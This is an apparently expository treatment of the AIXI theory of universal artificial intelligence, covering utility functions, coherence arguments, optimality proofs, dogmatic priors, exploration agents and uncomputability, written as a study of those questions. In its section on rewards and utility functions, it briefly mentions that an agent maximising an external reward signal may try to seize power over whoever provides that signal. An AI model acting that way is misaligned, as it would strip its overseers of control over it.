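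In a game, the opponent is part of the environment, and the reward arrives after the last move. An agent that knew it faced a perfect opponent would play the minimax strategy, which picks the move with the best outcome against the strongest replies. AIXI has to learn the rules from rewards, so it needs many games. If illegal moves lose the game at once, Hutter expects AIXI to learn first which moves are illegal. He then expects it to put off defeat for longer and longer until it wins by luck or guesses that checkmating the opponent is good. It could also exploit a weak opponent's mistakes, which a minimax player ignores. Hutter argues for this account of AIXI's progress informally and does not prove it.

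Function minimisation covers tasks such as finding the cheapest way to build a car, or the painting a certain person likes best, when the only way to evaluate a candidate is to try it. Suppose there are two ways to build the car, each equally likely to cost 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the first turns out to cost 2. The second has an expected cost of 2.5, so an agent that considers only the next trial will repeat the first forever. An agent that plans ahead also considers the one in four chance that the second costs 1, which would save 1 on every later trial, so it tries the second whenever more than three trials remain.

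AIXI can do supervised learning, in which a teacher shows correct examples, even though its only goal is reward. In Hutter's set-up, the observations include examples such as a picture with its name. Sometimes the name is missing, and the agent earns a reward for supplying it. Any short program that predicts the observations must already encode how names go with pictures. The agent then only has to learn from rewards that it should answer as the examples do, which takes a few bits of information. Without the examples, it would have to learn every name from rewards alone.

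### Rewards and utility functions

In all these cases, the reward is an input, like a camera image. AIXI starts with no information about what earns reward. Its hypotheses output rewards along with observations, so it learns what people will reward the same way it learns how objects fall.

The alternative is to build in a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history. The agent maximises the expected value of that number, whether or not its percepts include a reward. Wyeth and Hutter define such a version of AIXI, partly because an agent that maximises an external signal may try to seize power over whoever provides it. Ordinary AIXI with discounted rewards is a special case, as is Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility comes from observations that surprise it.

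Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that events far enough in the future make arbitrarily little difference to utility. The undiscounted button's utility function is not continuous, because an agent that has waited for a million steps could still end up with a utility of nearly 1 or of 0. Continuity also rules out unbounded utilities.

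As in Solomonoff induction, some hypotheses stop producing output at some point. The sum of rewards implicitly determined how the agent valued this outcome, but the change to utility functions leaves the choice open. If the agent treats the end of output as its own death, it has to assign a utility to a life that ends there. Wyeth and Hutter propose that the agent could instead treat the probability these hypotheses leave unassigned as ignorance about what comes next, and assume the worst continuation that the set of possible rewards allows.

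Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which an agent chooses between two actions, and each successive reward counts half as much as the one before. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The dangerous action gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If the agent receives nothing after the interaction ends, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1 and always choosing the dangerous one has a value of 2/3. If the agent instead assumes the worst possible continuation, it still receives 1 per cycle, because the only possible rewards in this example are 1 and 2. The dangerous policy then has a value of 4/3 and is the better choice. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance does not justify assuming the worst.

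### Why maximise expected utility?

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic justification for maximising expected utility. Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. Independence requires that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z, and likewise for other odds. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of them outweighs everything else.

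To see how the theorem works, suppose there is a best outcome and a worst one. For any other outcome, continuity guarantees some probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a gamble with a chance $p$ of the best and $1-p$ of the worst. This $p$ is the outcome's utility. Independence lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble. An even chance of outcomes with utilities 0.6 and 0.2 then becomes a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, and 0.4 is the lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers whichever lottery gives the greater chance of the best outcome, so it maximises expected utility.

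The theorem takes the probabilities as given. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) derives them as well, from requirements on the agent's behaviour. The paper considers bets whose payoff depends on which program is the true environment. The agent must label every bet as accept, reject or either. It must accept sums and multiples of acceptable bets, be willing to take any bet that cannot lose, and accept any bet certain to win.

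With two possible worlds, A and B, each bet is a point on a plane whose coordinates are its payoffs in the two worlds. Under the demands, the acceptable bets fill exactly one side of a straight line through the origin. If the agent is indifferent to a bet that loses 1 in A and wins 4 in B, it behaves as though A were four times as likely as B. With infinitely many worlds, the same argument gives each world a weight $p_j$, and the agent picks the policy with the highest weighted sum of rewards. Three more principles complete the derivation. Computability means that the worlds are programs, indifference gives each program a weight that depends only on its length, and time consistency requires the agent to update by Bayes' rule.

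The derivation makes the assumptions behind AIXI explicit, and some of them are strong. A person may accept a bet for one euro but refuse it for a million. The rule about multiples forbids this, so the payoffs must already be in units of utility. Indifference depends on how one describes the possibilities, as with the urn of black and white balls, and here the choice of universal machine determines the description. Requiring a decision on every bet is a form of completeness.

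### The dispute over completeness

Many writers on AI safety have argued that capable agents will maximise expected utility because agents that don't can be exploited. The standard example is a money pump, in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a little for each swap and ends up with the item they started with and less money. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses cases like this to defend all the conditions of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as requirements of rationality.

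Thornley (2023) objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result shows only what follows if preferences meet the four conditions. The complete class theorem, also often cited, does concern policies that do worse than some alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

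Completeness can fail without any obvious irrationality. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If adding a dollar to the egg still doesn't make them prefer it, they are not indifferent but have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. They might then trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and later trade the album for the egg alone, which leaves them a dollar worse off. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Under this policy, the person keeps the album because they have already turned down the egg with the dollar. The policy never requires an agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions assume completeness,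 so they don't work against such an agent.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that completeness seems quite reasonable, and challenged Thornley to describe a concrete, highly capable and economically useful system that lacks it. The challenge is fair, but it shifts the argument from theorems to a prediction about which systems people will build. Another reply is that an agent with this policy looks complete from the outside. Once it has chosen the album and refused the egg, an observer could assign it a utility function that ranks the album at least as high as the egg with the dollar. But the ranking would depend on which trades came first, so the observer could assign different utility functions to two agents with identical preferences.

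Utilities over whole histories, as Wyeth and Hutter use them, make it even easier to describe any agent as maximising something. For any deterministic policy, we can assign a utility of 1 to histories in which every action follows the policy, and $1 - 2^{-t}$ to histories that first depart from it at step $t$. This utility function is continuous, and the policy maximises it. The claim that capable agents maximise expected utility therefore constrains their behaviour only if it also limits what the utility can depend on, for instance to outcomes rather than the path to them. AIXI has complete preferences by definition, because every policy has a numerical value and any two numbers can be compared. Thornley's objection doesn't affect that definition, but it removes one reason to expect other capable agents to resemble AIXI.

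## How well does the agent provably do?

By definition, AIXI does best on average over all worlds, but this doesn't establish how well it does in any particular one. Hutter proved several encouraging theorems about this. However, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the main claims of optimality either depend on the choice of universal machine or hold for every agent.

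### Optimality on average

To compare agents across worlds, suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let $V_\nu^\pi$ be the average reward per cycle that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$, with the discount as the weights, so that this value also lies between 0 and 1. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a number by adding up an agent's values in all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

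$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu^\pi .$$

Researchers now call this sum Legg-Hutter intelligence. A program that plays perfect chess and does nothing else scores poorly, because chess is only one of many environments.

AIXI has the highest possible score because the sum equals the expected reward in the mixture, which AIXI maximises by definition. Every agent scores strictly between 0 and 1, because the reward is always 0 in some worlds and always 1 in others. An agent that minimises expected reward scores lowest. Scoring that badly is as hard as scoring well, because replacing every reward $r$ with $1-r$ turns a minimiser into a maximiser.

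Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every environment has a positive weight, so such a policy would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, but no policy has a higher average than AIXI.

A third result is that, as AIXI acts, its estimate of its own future reward converges to the true value with probability 1. This follows from the convergence of Solomonoff induction, applied to the percepts that AIXI's actions bring about. The result does not cover policies that AIXI does not follow. For example, an agent that always pulls a safe lever will learn that lever's reward but may never correct a wrong estimate of a risky lever's reward.

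### What an agent can hope for

No agent can do well in every computable world. Suppose that in one world, pulling the left lever first gives a reward of 0 in every cycle from then on, and pulling the right lever first gives 1. In another world, the levers are swapped. The agent has no evidence when it makes its first choice and cannot undo that choice. If it chooses wrongly, it gets one unit less reward in every cycle than it would have with the other lever.

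Theorists therefore use a weaker standard, asymptotic optimality. After a history $h$ in the true environment $\mu$, the agent's shortfall is

$$V_\mu^*(h) - V_\mu^\pi(h),$$

where $V_\mu^*(h)$ is the value of the best policy from that point on. An asymptotically optimal agent's shortfall tends to zero in every environment in the class. The standard forgives earlier mistakes, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible. An agent that has landed in the world of endless zeros has no shortfall at all.

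Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent meets this standard in some smaller classes of worlds. One class consists of worlds with finitely many situations, where the agent can get from any situation to any other, and what happens next depends only on the current situation and the action. If the agent's horizon keeps growing, it can always explore the whole world again, because the reward it loses by doing so shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the reward it still cares about.

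### Why AIXI stops exploring

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a compact proof that starts from a world with two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 1/2. The right lever starts a stretch without reward, after which the agent is back at the levers. The stretch is so long that an agent that starts it in cycle $t$ can expect a discounted value of at most $1/t$.

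Suppose AIXI pulled the right lever infinitely often. Its estimates of its own reward become accurate, so it would eventually expect almost no reward whenever it pulled that lever. But this world is deterministic and always fits the history, so the world's posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w$. Always pulling the left lever earns 1/2 in this world, so AIXI assigns that plan an expected value of at least $w/2$. Since AIXI maximises expected value, it cannot keep choosing a plan with a lower expected value. AIXI therefore pulls the right lever only finitely many times.

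In a second world, identical up to that point, the right lever gives a reward of 1 on every pull from then on. AIXI has the same history in both worlds, so it keeps pulling the left lever forever and gets 1/2 per cycle when it could get 1. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, because the agent settles for a strategy once further exploration no longer seems worthwhile.

The proof works for every prior that gives all computable environments some weight, so no choice of universal machine avoids the problem.

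This failure does not contradict AIXI's perfect score for intelligence, because the two standards depend on different parts of its lifetime. If the discount factor is 0.99 per cycle, rewards after the first 459 cycles make up less than 1 percent of the value that enters the score. An agent that gets stuck in cycle 1,000 loses almost nothing by that measure, even if it stays stuck for a billion cycles.

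### A prior that makes all actions equal

Orseau's agent at least explores for a while. Leike and Hutter looked for universal machines on which AIXI goes wrong from the start.

Leike and Hutter's first example applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles and two actions, 0 and 1. They modify an ordinary universal machine so that it reads an $m$-bit mask before each program. If the mask has a 1 in the position for a given cycle, the machine swaps the agent's action in that cycle before passing it to the program. The modified machine is still universal, since it can run every program of the original one with $m$ extra bits.

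All $2^m$ masks have the same length, so every program appears with every mask at equal weight. For each world where action 1 is rewarded in the first cycle, there is an equally weighted world where action 0 is rewarded instead. Experience doesn't break the tie, because the mask bits the agent hasn't yet learned about remain as uncertain as fair coin flips. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this prior the indifference prior.

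The example is rather artificial, because the modified machine has no program of $m$ bits or fewer and its builder has to know the agent's lifetime in advance. If the agent lives longer than $m$ cycles, the theorem no longer holds. Leike and Hutter point out that Solomonoff induction has a similar weakness. If the shortest program for a sequence is longer than $m$ bits, Solomonoff induction is not guaranteed to make fewer than $m$ errors in its first $m$ predictions.

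### A prior that threatens the agent

The second example, the dogmatic prior, is harder to dismiss. It can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as "always pull the left lever".

Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and define a new environment $\nu$. As long as the agent follows the chosen policy, $\nu$ behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts. After the first departure, it gives a reward of 0 forever. They then form a new mixture,

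$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so $\xi'$ is also a universal mixture.

Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. The weights are then 0.5 and 0.005, which come to about 99 percent and 1 percent after normalising. Suppose experience has taught the agent that the left lever pays 0.3 on average, while the right lever would in fact always pay 1. The expected values are

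$$\text{left: } 0.3, \qquad \text{right: at most } 0.99 \times 0 + 0.0099 \times 1 = 0.0099 .$$

The agent pulls the left lever, and would do so even if the ordinary mixture $\xi$ already assigned probability 1 to the right lever paying 1.

More experience does not help, because the two components make identical predictions about the left lever. After a million pulls of it, their weights are still 99 to 1. A single reward from the right lever would refute $\nu$, but the agent never tries it. The agent will certainly follow the chosen policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 reward per cycle from it, but below that it has little to lose by deviating.

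The same construction shows that on some machines AIXI does not predict sequences nearly as well as Solomonoff induction, which answers an open question of Hutter's. A policy that guesses every third bit correctly and gets the others wrong earns an average reward of 1/3 per cycle, so a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow it forever, although tossing a coin would earn 1/2. An AIXI that only ever looks one cycle ahead succeeds at this task, because it loses nothing by trying the other guess whenever the policy is about to guess wrongly.

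Leike and Hutter note that the problem affects Bayesian agents in general if any prior is allowed. In a row of slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent playing any machine with a positive average payout. One exception is the class of finite worlds in which the agent can get from any situation to any other, provided the agent's horizon grows without limit.

### AIXI at the bottom of the scale

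A suitable dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy, including one whose Legg-Hutter intelligence is arbitrarily close to the minimum. Such a policy only needs to list what the reward minimiser would do in the first few hundred cycles, since discounting makes the rest irrelevant. An AIXI that uses one machine for its prior can therefore score near the bottom of an intelligence scale based on another.

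One can also keep AIXI the same and change the intelligence scale. Suppose AIXI's first action is to pull the left lever. We put 99.9 percent of the weight on a world where this leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, and the remaining 0.1 percent on an ordinary universal mixture. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with the right lever scores at least 0.999. With another choice of machine, an agent that never does anything has almost the highest possible intelligence.

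Pareto optimality does not depend on the machine, but Leike and Hutter proved that it is trivial, because every policy has it. If a rival does better than a given policy in some world, the two must choose different actions after some history. Another world can replay the percepts in that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the given policy's action and 0 forever otherwise. This world is computable even if the policy is not, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action. The given policy does better there than its rival, so no such rival can match it in every world. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

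### Why a predictor survives a bad machine

The invariance theorem, which bounds how much the choice of machine can change the length of a description, still applies to all of these priors. In the example above, the dogmatic mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least 0.005 times the probability that the ordinary mixture gives it. Used purely as a predictor, it therefore loses at most $\log_2 200$ bits (about 7.6) more than the ordinary mixture over all time. It loses nothing extra while the agent keeps pulling the left lever, because the two mixtures then make the same predictions.

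A predictor has to overcome a factor of 200 in the weights only once. It sees the next symbol regardless of what it predicted, and every hypothesis that predicted a different one loses weight. False hypotheses that affect its forecasts therefore cannot keep most of the weight for long.

An agent sees only the results of its own actions. The hypothesis that the right lever leads to endless zeros is false, but nothing the agent observes contradicts it. The factor of 200 therefore stays the same and determines the agent's action in every cycle. AIXI's estimate of its own reward is perfectly accurate throughout, as Hutter's convergence theorem guarantees.

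Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since what counts as intelligent behaviour depends on the universal machine.

### The search for a natural machine

One reply is that nobody would choose a machine with a threat built into it. Making this precise requires a criterion that separates natural machines from unnatural ones. Markus Müller looked for one in 2010 by imagining a random walk among universal machines, in which each machine is more likely to simulate another if it needs a shorter program to do so. Stable frequencies in this walk could have served as weights for the machines, but he found that the walk never settles into them.

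Another idea is to fix a reference machine and accept another machine only if each can imitate the other with a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter calculated the interpreter lengths for their examples. The modified machine behind the indifference prior needs $m$ extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, so this test would exclude it for long lifetimes. The dogmatic machine needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, which is 7 in the example. In the other direction, the length depends mainly on the complexity of the reference machine and the chosen policy, and a policy such as "always pull the left lever" is very simple. A dogmatic machine can therefore pass the test, and someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

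AIXI would plausibly not be dogmatic on an ordinary programming language, though this is not a theorem. A program that punishes the agent for pulling the right lever has a counterpart of about the same length that rewards it forever for doing so. These punishments and rewards should roughly cancel, so the decision would depend on the hypotheses that describe the world as it is. Even if this is right, it only addresses the bad priors, because Orseau's result holds on every machine.

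### Adding exploration

Leike and Hutter trace both problems to insufficient exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, when it still relies heavily on its prior, and if it explores too little, the prior's errors persist. The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward alone would justify.

An occasional random action may not be enough to make an agent asymptotically optimal. Leike describes a set of worlds in which a path to a high reward opens at some unknown time, and the agent can only find out whether it is open by walking it to the end. To be asymptotically optimal, the agent has to keep making these trips forever, because the path may have opened since the last one. Each trip has to last for the agent's whole effective horizon, which is the number of cycles that carry nearly all the weight in its discounted reward.

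In 2013 Tor Lattimore designed BayesExp, an agent based on this principle that adds periods of deliberate exploration to the ordinary Bayesian plan. For any choice of universal machine, its average shortfall over time tends to zero in every computable environment, provided that its horizon grows more slowly than its age. If the horizon were a fixed fraction of its age, exploration would take up a constant share of its time.

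Under Thompson sampling, the agent picks one environment at random, with the posterior weights as the probabilities, and follows the best policy for that environment over a whole effective horizon before picking again. With the dogmatic weights above, it would act on one of the ordinary hypotheses about once in 100 draws, so it would soon pull the right lever and discover that the threat was false.

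Leike proves that this agent's expected shortfall tends to zero in any countable class of environments that contains the true one, without conditions on the discount. He also gives an informal explanation. If the environment the agent draws predicts more reward than the agent receives, the agent learns from the difference. It may learn nothing from a draw that predicts too little reward. But the true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent also keeps making good draws, and the rewards from these refute the pessimistic hypotheses.

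The guarantee concerns the average over possible lives. In a single life, the agent goes on making costly experiments forever, though they become rarer.

Leike also gives an example in which Thompson sampling loses far more reward than a Bayesian agent does. There are 101 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.995. One of the other 100 always gives 1 and the rest give nothing, but the agent does not know which one is best. With a discount factor of 0.99, a Bayesian agent pulls the first lever forever, and over 100 rounds it loses a total reward of 0.5 compared with an agent that knows the best lever. A Thompson sampler tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, and loses a total reward of about 50. Most people would prefer the Bayesian agent's behavior here, even though the Thompson sampler ends up with the better lever.

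Leike mentions a third route to asymptotic optimality, optimism, which Peter Sunehag and Hutter developed from 2012 on. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that its evidence still allows. The dogmatic threat would not deter it, since there is always some hypothesis under which the untried lever gives a reward of 1.

All of these agents can fall into traps. Leike and Hutter observe that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can even become asymptotically optimal by getting stuck where its actions no longer affect its reward, because every policy is then optimal.

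A stricter standard is regret, the total reward the agent has lost since the beginning compared with the best policy. Leike proves that if an agent's expected shortfall tends to zero, its regret per cycle does too, provided that the world lets it recover from mistakes while losing less and less reward over time. The discount must also fall steadily, with a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. Ordinary geometric discounting meets these discount conditions, but it makes the recovery condition very demanding. The agent's horizon never grows, so the world must allow faster and faster recoveries.

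### An agent without a model of the world

The agents described so far all keep track of hypotheses about their environment. Much of practical reinforcement learning is instead model-free, meaning the system learns the value of its actions directly from experience. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, the first model-free agent proven to behave near-optimally in general environments. The name stands for Universal AI with Q-Induction, because researchers write the value of an action as Q.

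For each available action, AIQI uses its history to estimate the total discounted reward over the next $H$ cycles, without simulating the world or planning ahead. It then takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small fixed probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

The agent learns the true reward over $H$ cycles only after those cycles have passed. Kim and Lee solve the problem of this delay by inserting past totals into the history at every $N$th cycle, where $N$ is at least $H$, so that each total is available before the next prediction that uses it. The agent has $N$ predictors, one for each possible starting point, and uses them in turn.

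For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, Kim and Lee show how to set these numbers so that, with probability 1, the agent's shortfall eventually stays within the tolerance. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, for example, their theorem requires random actions at most once in 10,000 cycles, predictions about 900 cycles ahead, and totals inserted about every 1,300 cycles. In contrast, Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can achieve a tolerance below 1/4 in all computable environments.

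The proof looks at how much AIQI would gain by choosing the best action once and then returning to its usual behaviour. As its estimates become accurate, this one-step gain becomes small. To get from single steps to whole policies, Kim and Lee show that the full shortfall is at most

$$\gamma^L + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \gamma^l\, d_l ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $d_l$ is the expected one-step gain $l$ cycles ahead, along the path where the agent improves its behaviour. The first term shrinks as $L$ grows and the others shrink as the agent learns. The random actions keep the estimates honest for actions that the agent does not currently favour.

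The main assumption, known as a grain of truth, is that the predictor's hypotheses include the true probabilities of the agent's own future rewards. This is more demanding than the corresponding assumption for AIXI, because those rewards depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that can answer questions about programs that use the same devices.

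The theorem also does not indicate how long learning takes. Suppose the agent must take ten particular actions in a row to get the only large reward, and has no reason to favour any of them. With two actions to choose from at each step and the settings above, the chance of making these ten choices at random is about $10^{-43}$ per attempt. If a fatal action is always available, AIQI eventually takes it, after about 20,000 cycles on average, and its shortfall is zero from then on.

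AIXI still has one clear advantage over AIQI, which Kim and Lee prove can fail to learn from a record of someone else's behaviour. If a chess player always opens brilliantly but then blunders and loses, AIQI will learn that brilliant openings lead to defeat. An agent with a model of chess can work out what would have happened with better play. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy can learn to act optimally from such a record in every world in a given class, AIXI with a prior over that class can too.

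### AIXI as a ceiling on intelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg, Hutter and Orseau wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses Legg-Hutter intelligence as a rough scale for future AI systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at about the level of a median person. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far above that and outperforms large groups of human experts at almost everything. AIXI is at the top, as the limit that increasingly powerful systems approach.

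The scale is meant to help people think about broader and broader sets of tasks, and its score is explicitly not intended for literal use.

Each universal machine has its own ceiling. If two machines can imitate each other with 7-bit interpreters, the weights they give environments can differ by a factor of $2^7$, or 128. An agent that scores 0.9 on one machine is then only certain to score at least 0.007 on the other. Since all scores lie between 0 and 1, the invariance theorem guarantees almost nothing about an agent's score, even for machines this similar. Ranking ASI above AGI requires assuming that the machine is reasonable, and nobody has a definition of that. The ranking is still credible, because a system that does better than people at almost every task they care about would do better on any scale that gives those tasks most of the weight. But this argument relies on the list of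 human tasks, not on the universal prior.

The ceiling is also not a limit on performance in the actual world. *From AGI to ASI* presents AIXI's stopping exploration once it is certain enough as a natural feature. In Orseau's second world, AIXI forever misses half of the available reward because it stops exploring, and an agent that is less intelligent by the Legg-Hutter measure could earn twice as much.

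*From AGI to ASI* accepts that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggests training an approximate universal predictor on as much data as possible from the sources that interest us. It also argues that a trained language model should be compared with an AIXI that has received the same training data. Data on this scale would correct most of AIXI's false predictions, and a record of people exploring the world would teach it much that it might never have tried to find out. But if AIXI only observes what other people did, the record contains none of its own actions. A hypothesis that predicts zero reward forever if AIXI departs from some policy can therefore be consistent with all the data, so the data would not rule it out.

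## Why can it not be computed?

No program can compute AIXI exactly, however much time and memory it has. A program could compute cut-down versions, such as Hutter's AIXItl, but would take far too long to finish. Faster computers would help only with these cut-down versions.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the halting problem

One cannot find $K(x)$ by running every program, shortest first, and stopping at the first one that prints $x$ and halts, because some programs run forever. A short program that is still running after a billion steps may be about to print $x$, or it may never halt. One can run all the programs in turns and keep the shortest that has succeeded so far, which gives an estimate that can fall but never rise. The 160-bit Python program for the alternating string shows that the string's complexity is at most 160 bits, but does not rule out a shorter program.

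Turing proved in 1936 that no general test can determine which programs halt. If such a test existed, someone could write a program $D$ that reads a program's code and tests whether that program halts when given its own code as input. $D$ then runs forever if the answer is yes and halts if it is no. Given its own code, $D$ would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so the test cannot exist.

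This rules out the obvious method of finding $K$, but not all others. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) cites a 1995 paper by Chaitin and two colleagues that connects $K$ directly to the halting problem. One version of the argument shows that a program that computes $K$ could be used to solve the halting problem.

Suppose we could compute $K$ and wanted to know which programs of up to 1,000 bits halt. We compute $K$ for every string of 2,000 bits. For each string with a complexity below 2,000, we run programs of that length in turns until one prints the string, which must happen eventually. Let $T$ be the most steps that any of these shortest programs took. Then every program of up to 1,000 bits that halts does so within $T$ steps.

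Suppose a program of at most 1,000 bits halts, but only after programs of fewer than 2,000 bits have had time to print every string with complexity below 2,000. We could use it as a clock. A new program could run the clock, count its steps, run all programs of fewer than 2,000 bits for that many steps, and print the first 2,000-bit string that none of them had printed. That string's complexity would be at least 2,000, because every string with a lower complexity would already have been printed. But the new program consists only of the clock and some fixed instructions. If the instructions take fewer than 1,000 bits, the whole program is shorter than 2,000 bits, so the string it prints has a complexity below 2,000, which is a contradiction.

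So we could find out whether any of these programs halts by running it for $T$ steps, and the same argument works for longer programs. Turing proved that no program can decide this for every program, so no program computes $K$.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The universal prior $M$ sums over all programs instead of looking for the shortest, but its predictions still cannot be computed. In 1963, Putnam published an argument that no predictor this general can be computable, however it works. He was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which sought a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Sterkenburg presents the argument as a conflict between two requirements. The method should eventually detect any pattern that a program can generate, so that its probability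 for the correct next observation rises above one half and stays there. The method should also be computable, so that people can use it.

Take any computable predictor $p$ and build a sequence $z$ one bit at a time:

$$z_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p(1 \mid z_1 \dots z_t) \ge \tfrac12,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each bit of $z$ is one to which $p$ assigned a probability of one half or less. A program can generate $z$ by running $p$ at every step, so $z$ is a computable pattern that $p$ never learns to predict.

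Laplace's rule for sunrises shows how simple such a sequence can be. After $n$ bits, of which $s$ were 1s, the rule gives a probability of $(s+1)/(n+2)$ that the next bit is a 1. The first forecast is 1/2, so the sequence begins with a 0. The forecast falls to 1/3, so the next bit is a 1. The forecast is then 1/2 again, so a 0 follows, and then 2/5, so a 1 follows. The sequence continues as 010101..., and Laplace's rule never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. Adding a hypothesis of alternating bits would fix this case, but the new rule would also be computable, so there would be another sequence for which it never gives the correct bit a probability above one half.

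The predictor $p$ has a log loss of at least 1 bit at every step, while the program that generates $z$ predicts it perfectly, so after a million steps $p$'s regret against that program is at least a million bits. For each computable forecaster, $M$'s regret stays below a fixed bound, so $M$ cannot be computable.

Carnap replied that he would consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of observations just before it. This excludes one of Putnam's examples, a law that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red, which Carnap thought no physicist would take seriously. Putnam had already argued that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so an adequate formal method must be able to as well. Carnap has a point, since generating the sequence on which a sophisticated predictor fails may require running that predictor at every step, and we have no reason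 to think nature does this. But this defence does not work for Solomonoff's theory, whose main attraction is that it covers every computable pattern.

Putnam thought working scientists escape the argument because they can consider hypotheses in the order people propose them and use the first that fits all the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the scientists will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg replies that Bayesian methods are in the same position once we distinguish a general scheme from a specific method. A Bayesian can also add hypotheses as people think of them, and any fixed program for proposing hypotheses must either miss some computable pattern or include rules that sometimes fail to produce a forecast.

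### Approximating the prior from below

Levin's version of Solomonoff's theory keeps Putnam's first requirement and relaxes the second. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg explains the idea with functions on whole numbers. If a program could list all the computable functions $f_1, f_2, f_3, \dots$ that always give an answer, then $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$ would be another such function. But $g$ differs from every function on the list, so no program can produce the list. The contradiction disappears if the list may include functions that give no answer on some inputs. Then $g$ can be, say, the seventh function, as long as its program runs forever on the input 7.

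Lower semicomputable semimeasures make a similar allowance for probabilities, so their mixture can belong to the class it dominates, and a program can approximate it from below.

This solves the problem for the prior but not for the predictions. A prediction is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, and the running totals for both numbers rise as more programs finish. Suppose the totals are 0.008 for $x1$ and 0.010 for $x$, which gives a probability of 80 percent for a 1. Another program then prints $x$ followed by a 0 and adds 0.010 to the total for $x$, so the prediction drops to 40 percent. If the next program prints $x$ followed by a 1 and adds 0.030 to both totals, the prediction rises to 76 percent.

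Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that no method can approximate these predictions from below. Sterkenburg later found a shorter proof. Suppose a program could produce lower bounds for the predictions that rise towards the true values. We write 1s until the lower bound for another 1 exceeds one half, then write a 0 and start a new run of 1s, repeating this forever. Each run eventually ends because the predictor learns every computable sequence, including any finite string followed by endless 1s.

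The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives the wrong bit a probability above one half infinitely often, which contradicts the proof that it learns every computable sequence. The argument depends on using lower bounds, which never have to be revised downward, whereas an ordinary guess that exceeds one half may later fall below it.

The predictions are still limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right value. It can do this by dividing one running total by the other, though a later guess may be worse than an earlier one.

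Sterkenburg shows that Putnam's original argument applies again if every limit-computable predictor counts as a legitimate method. A program that could determine which other programs halt could build a limit-computable sequence that defeats any given limit-computable predictor. The same argument applies at every higher level of uncomputability.

Correcting for the missing probability does not make the predictions computable either. Leike and Hutter show that rescaling the predictions so that they add up to one leaves them only limit-computable. If we instead discard every program that eventually stops printing, the predictions on some universal machines are not even limit-computable. To keep a program, we would have to establish that it prints forever, and each further bit may take arbitrarily long to appear.

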